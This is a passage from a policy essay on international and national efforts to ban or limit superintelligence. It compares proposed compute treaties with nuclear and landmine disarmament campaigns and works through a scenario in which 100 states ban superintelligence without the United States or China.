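- **Training.** Signatories would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so the ban would cover models much weaker than today's best.
- **Chips.** Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored site.
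- **Research.** A new international body would control or prohibit work on more efficient training methods.
- **Enforcement.** Members could use sanctions against anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, limited cyber or military attacks.

The models for international rules on frontier AI are the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, not the landmine ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical regimes the strongest precedents because they combine legal duties with inspection. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Nobel laureates and former heads of state signed, cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can cooperate.

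The restrictions on research are necessary because a limit on computing power becomes less effective over time. Barnett, who works at MIRI, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years at the slowest rate and in just over a year at the fastest. The precedents MIRI's summary gives for controlling research are American laws, such as the 1946 act that made nuclear research secret, so the research restrictions are the part with the least support from past treaties.

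The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, has objected that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing more than $53 billion in planned AI investment by Alibaba. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports this objection but argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium.

The disagreement is mostly about risk. Suppose a leader values winning the race at 100 and losing control of the resulting AI at −1,000. If the chance of losing control is r, racing is worth

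100 × (1 − r) − 1,000 × r

which is positive only when r is below 1/11, or about 9%. A president who puts the risk at 2% gets 78 and races. One who puts it at 20% gets −120 and would rather that nobody raced. But a frightened president still gains little by stopping alone, because the rival may lose control too. The objection about China therefore counts against stopping alone, but not against a joint agreement that both sides can check.

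China may be easier to persuade than American officials assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. At the Security Council in September 2026, China called for shared global governance of AI, while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China's statements are weak evidence, though. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls China's position on autonomous weapons strategically ambiguous and says its army is trying to automate nearly every aspect of warfare. In the same week as the Security Council meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according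 to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But he was rejecting a "globalist scheme", which does not rule out a bargain with Beijing alone.

MIRI's plan would bring back the veto that landmine campaigners worked to escape. The council running the agreement would decide unanimously and would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block a tighter limit. The two countries probably would not join without that power.

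Arms control between great powers also depends on norms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that neither side could switch off the other's chips and concludes that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, because someone has already built a frontier data center in about that time and members need to be able to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. MIRI proposes twelve months' notice. The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months, and five countries left it within a year once they felt threatened. Researchers have also criticized proposals for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, arguing that AI moves faster than institutions can and that private actors play a much larger part in it (*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*,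 2025).

If the aim is to stop superintelligence, MIRI is right about which countries have to sign a treaty. The landmine and cluster munitions campaigns offer little guidance on how to get those countries to sign, because they succeeded by concluding treaties without them.

### National law on a few companies

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that, despite attempts at treaties, most hard regulation of AI has come from states, above all through the EU's AI Act. One practical reason to expect this to continue is that a single American statute would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, whereas a law in one country could do little about landmines when more than fifty countries made them.

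National law would also make a treaty easier. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same equipment and powers whether they want to slow, steer or halt AI development. A country that already tracks its chips and inspects its own developers could show foreign inspectors the results.

The obvious difficulty is competition with China. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If so, the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023 would use up most of the lead unless China paused too. A statute also depends on continued support in the legislature, and so far legislators have regulated how companies handle risk rather than how far they may develop AI.

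Countries without leading AI companies can still regulate what those companies sell, but sometimes too late to change the model itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that the EU could shape frontier models only if it specified its requirements early enough. A developer can add a warning label in a week, but changing how a model behaves may require retraining it.

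National law is therefore the best available route for testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It does not require other countries' consent, and it has already produced binding rules, while the international talks have produced declarations. National law is only a start towards a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a government that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence would be under great pressure to repeal its own ban.

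### What weapons campaigners now advise

In May 2026 Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which had worked with Human Rights Watch on *Losing Humanity*, published *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament*, a guide for campaigners based on interviews with fourteen of them. The guide describes a movement in difficulty, with countries leaving treaties, visas for meetings in New York harder to get, and global humanitarian funding down by more than 30% in a year.

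Much of its advice moves campaigners away from the methods of the 1990s:

- **Lobby capitals more than diplomats.** Domestic policymakers now drive national decisions, and local groups persuade them better than foreign ones. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion wanted campaigners to speak "less in Geneva and more in Nairobi and Brussels and DC".
- **Appeal to national security** as well as to compassion. The guide argues that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal.
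- **Work with business.** ICAN, the campaign against nuclear weapons, has worked for years with an Italian bank that tells its clients about disarmament.
- **Approach opponents** on particular points where interests overlap.
- **Use regional meetings,** such as those on autonomous weapons in Costa Rica, the Philippines, and Trinidad and Tobago, to gather support before a global negotiation.

The guide covers weapons, not frontier AI in general, but AI campaigners already follow much of its advice. Miotti and Browne both present superintelligence as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon's signature on the 2025 superintelligence statement may matter more in Washington than another signature from a disarmament group.

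A ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal only if the enemy joins and complies, as Finland and its neighbours pointed out when they left the Mine Ban Treaty. The security case for a ban is stronger for superintelligence if campaigners are right that its makers could not control it, because building it would then endanger the country that built it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of a book arguing for a ban, calls AI development "a race to suicide". Anyone who thinks companies will keep control has no reason to accept that, so campaigners first have to win the technical argument about control.

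The guide's advice to include survivors is harder to apply to frontier AI. A landmine survivor could tell a minister what the treaty would have prevented, but no one can speak as a survivor of human extinction. People harmed by today's AI could still argue for rules on it.

### If 100 states banned superintelligence

Suppose 100 countries adopt a treaty banning the development of superintelligence, but the United States and China do not join. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* is the most developed plan for using such a coalition. The agreement it proposes would take effect once members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan and Britain would probably meet the economic threshold by themselves. To meet the population threshold, they would also need India, or several countries the size of Brazil or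 Nigeria.

**Markets.** Members could refuse to buy AI services from any company trying to build superintelligence. A company that made $100 billion a year, $40 billion of it from members, might then drop the project if it was already unsure about it, but not if it expected superintelligence to be worth trillions. Members would also lose the best AI tools. Brookings doubts that any coalition of middle powers could match American spending, so replacements would be worse for some time, and businesses would lobby for exemptions.

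The coalition's power over chips would depend on which countries had joined. If the Netherlands were a member, it could stop ASML from selling new machines for making advanced chips, and from servicing existing ones, when the chips might go to a banned project. Taiwan could stop TSMC's exports but would be very unlikely to, because it relies on the United States for its defence. Restrictions would slow the expansion of American and Chinese data centers over several years, but would not affect the chips already in them. They would also give both countries another reason to build their own supply.

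**Staff.** Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban would directly affect one of the leading companies. Members could make it a crime for residents to work on superintelligence and offer researchers other jobs. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so each departure matters. But he warns that researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and many would have well-paid offers from California. Because of the ban, companies would lose some people who already had doubts and face a few months of disruption.

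**Investors.** Pension funds and banks in member countries could sell their shares in AI companies, and campaigners could publish lists of those that did not, as ICAN does for companies that invest in making nuclear weapons. The effect would be small, because other investors could buy the shares and Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

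**Reputation.** American officials would have to explain why they had stayed out. Trump's speech suggests that his administration would be happy to do so, but a later one might be uncomfortable, as Obama's was about staying out of the landmine treaty. Company leaders would find it more awkward, because several have said that the technology could kill everyone. Their staff, customers and home legislators could ask why 100 governments had taken that warning more seriously than they had.

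Companies in the United States and China could keep training larger models, with state support if they needed it, and neither government would have to allow inspections of its data centers. People in the 100 member countries would still be exposed to whatever went wrong, since a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes and run on a few chips.

The coalition plan's answer to this is to raise the penalties step by step to full economic isolation and, in extreme cases, to treat dangerous AI research as grounds for self-defence. Both targets have nuclear weapons, so a military threat would be reckless and hard to believe. The United States could also press members one at a time, by threatening their trade or defence, until some left the coalition. By the plan's own account, even complete isolation might fail once a superpower believed superintelligence was close.

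So the treaty would have to come early, while the leading governments were still unsure what they would gain. Canada took fourteen months to get from Axworthy's invitation to a signed landmine treaty, even with about 50 governments already asking for one. With a similar start, 100 states could have a treaty in force in two or three years. It would not stop a determined superpower, but it would give campaigners in Washington their first example of a binding ban on superintelligence that other countries had accepted and Congress could copy.
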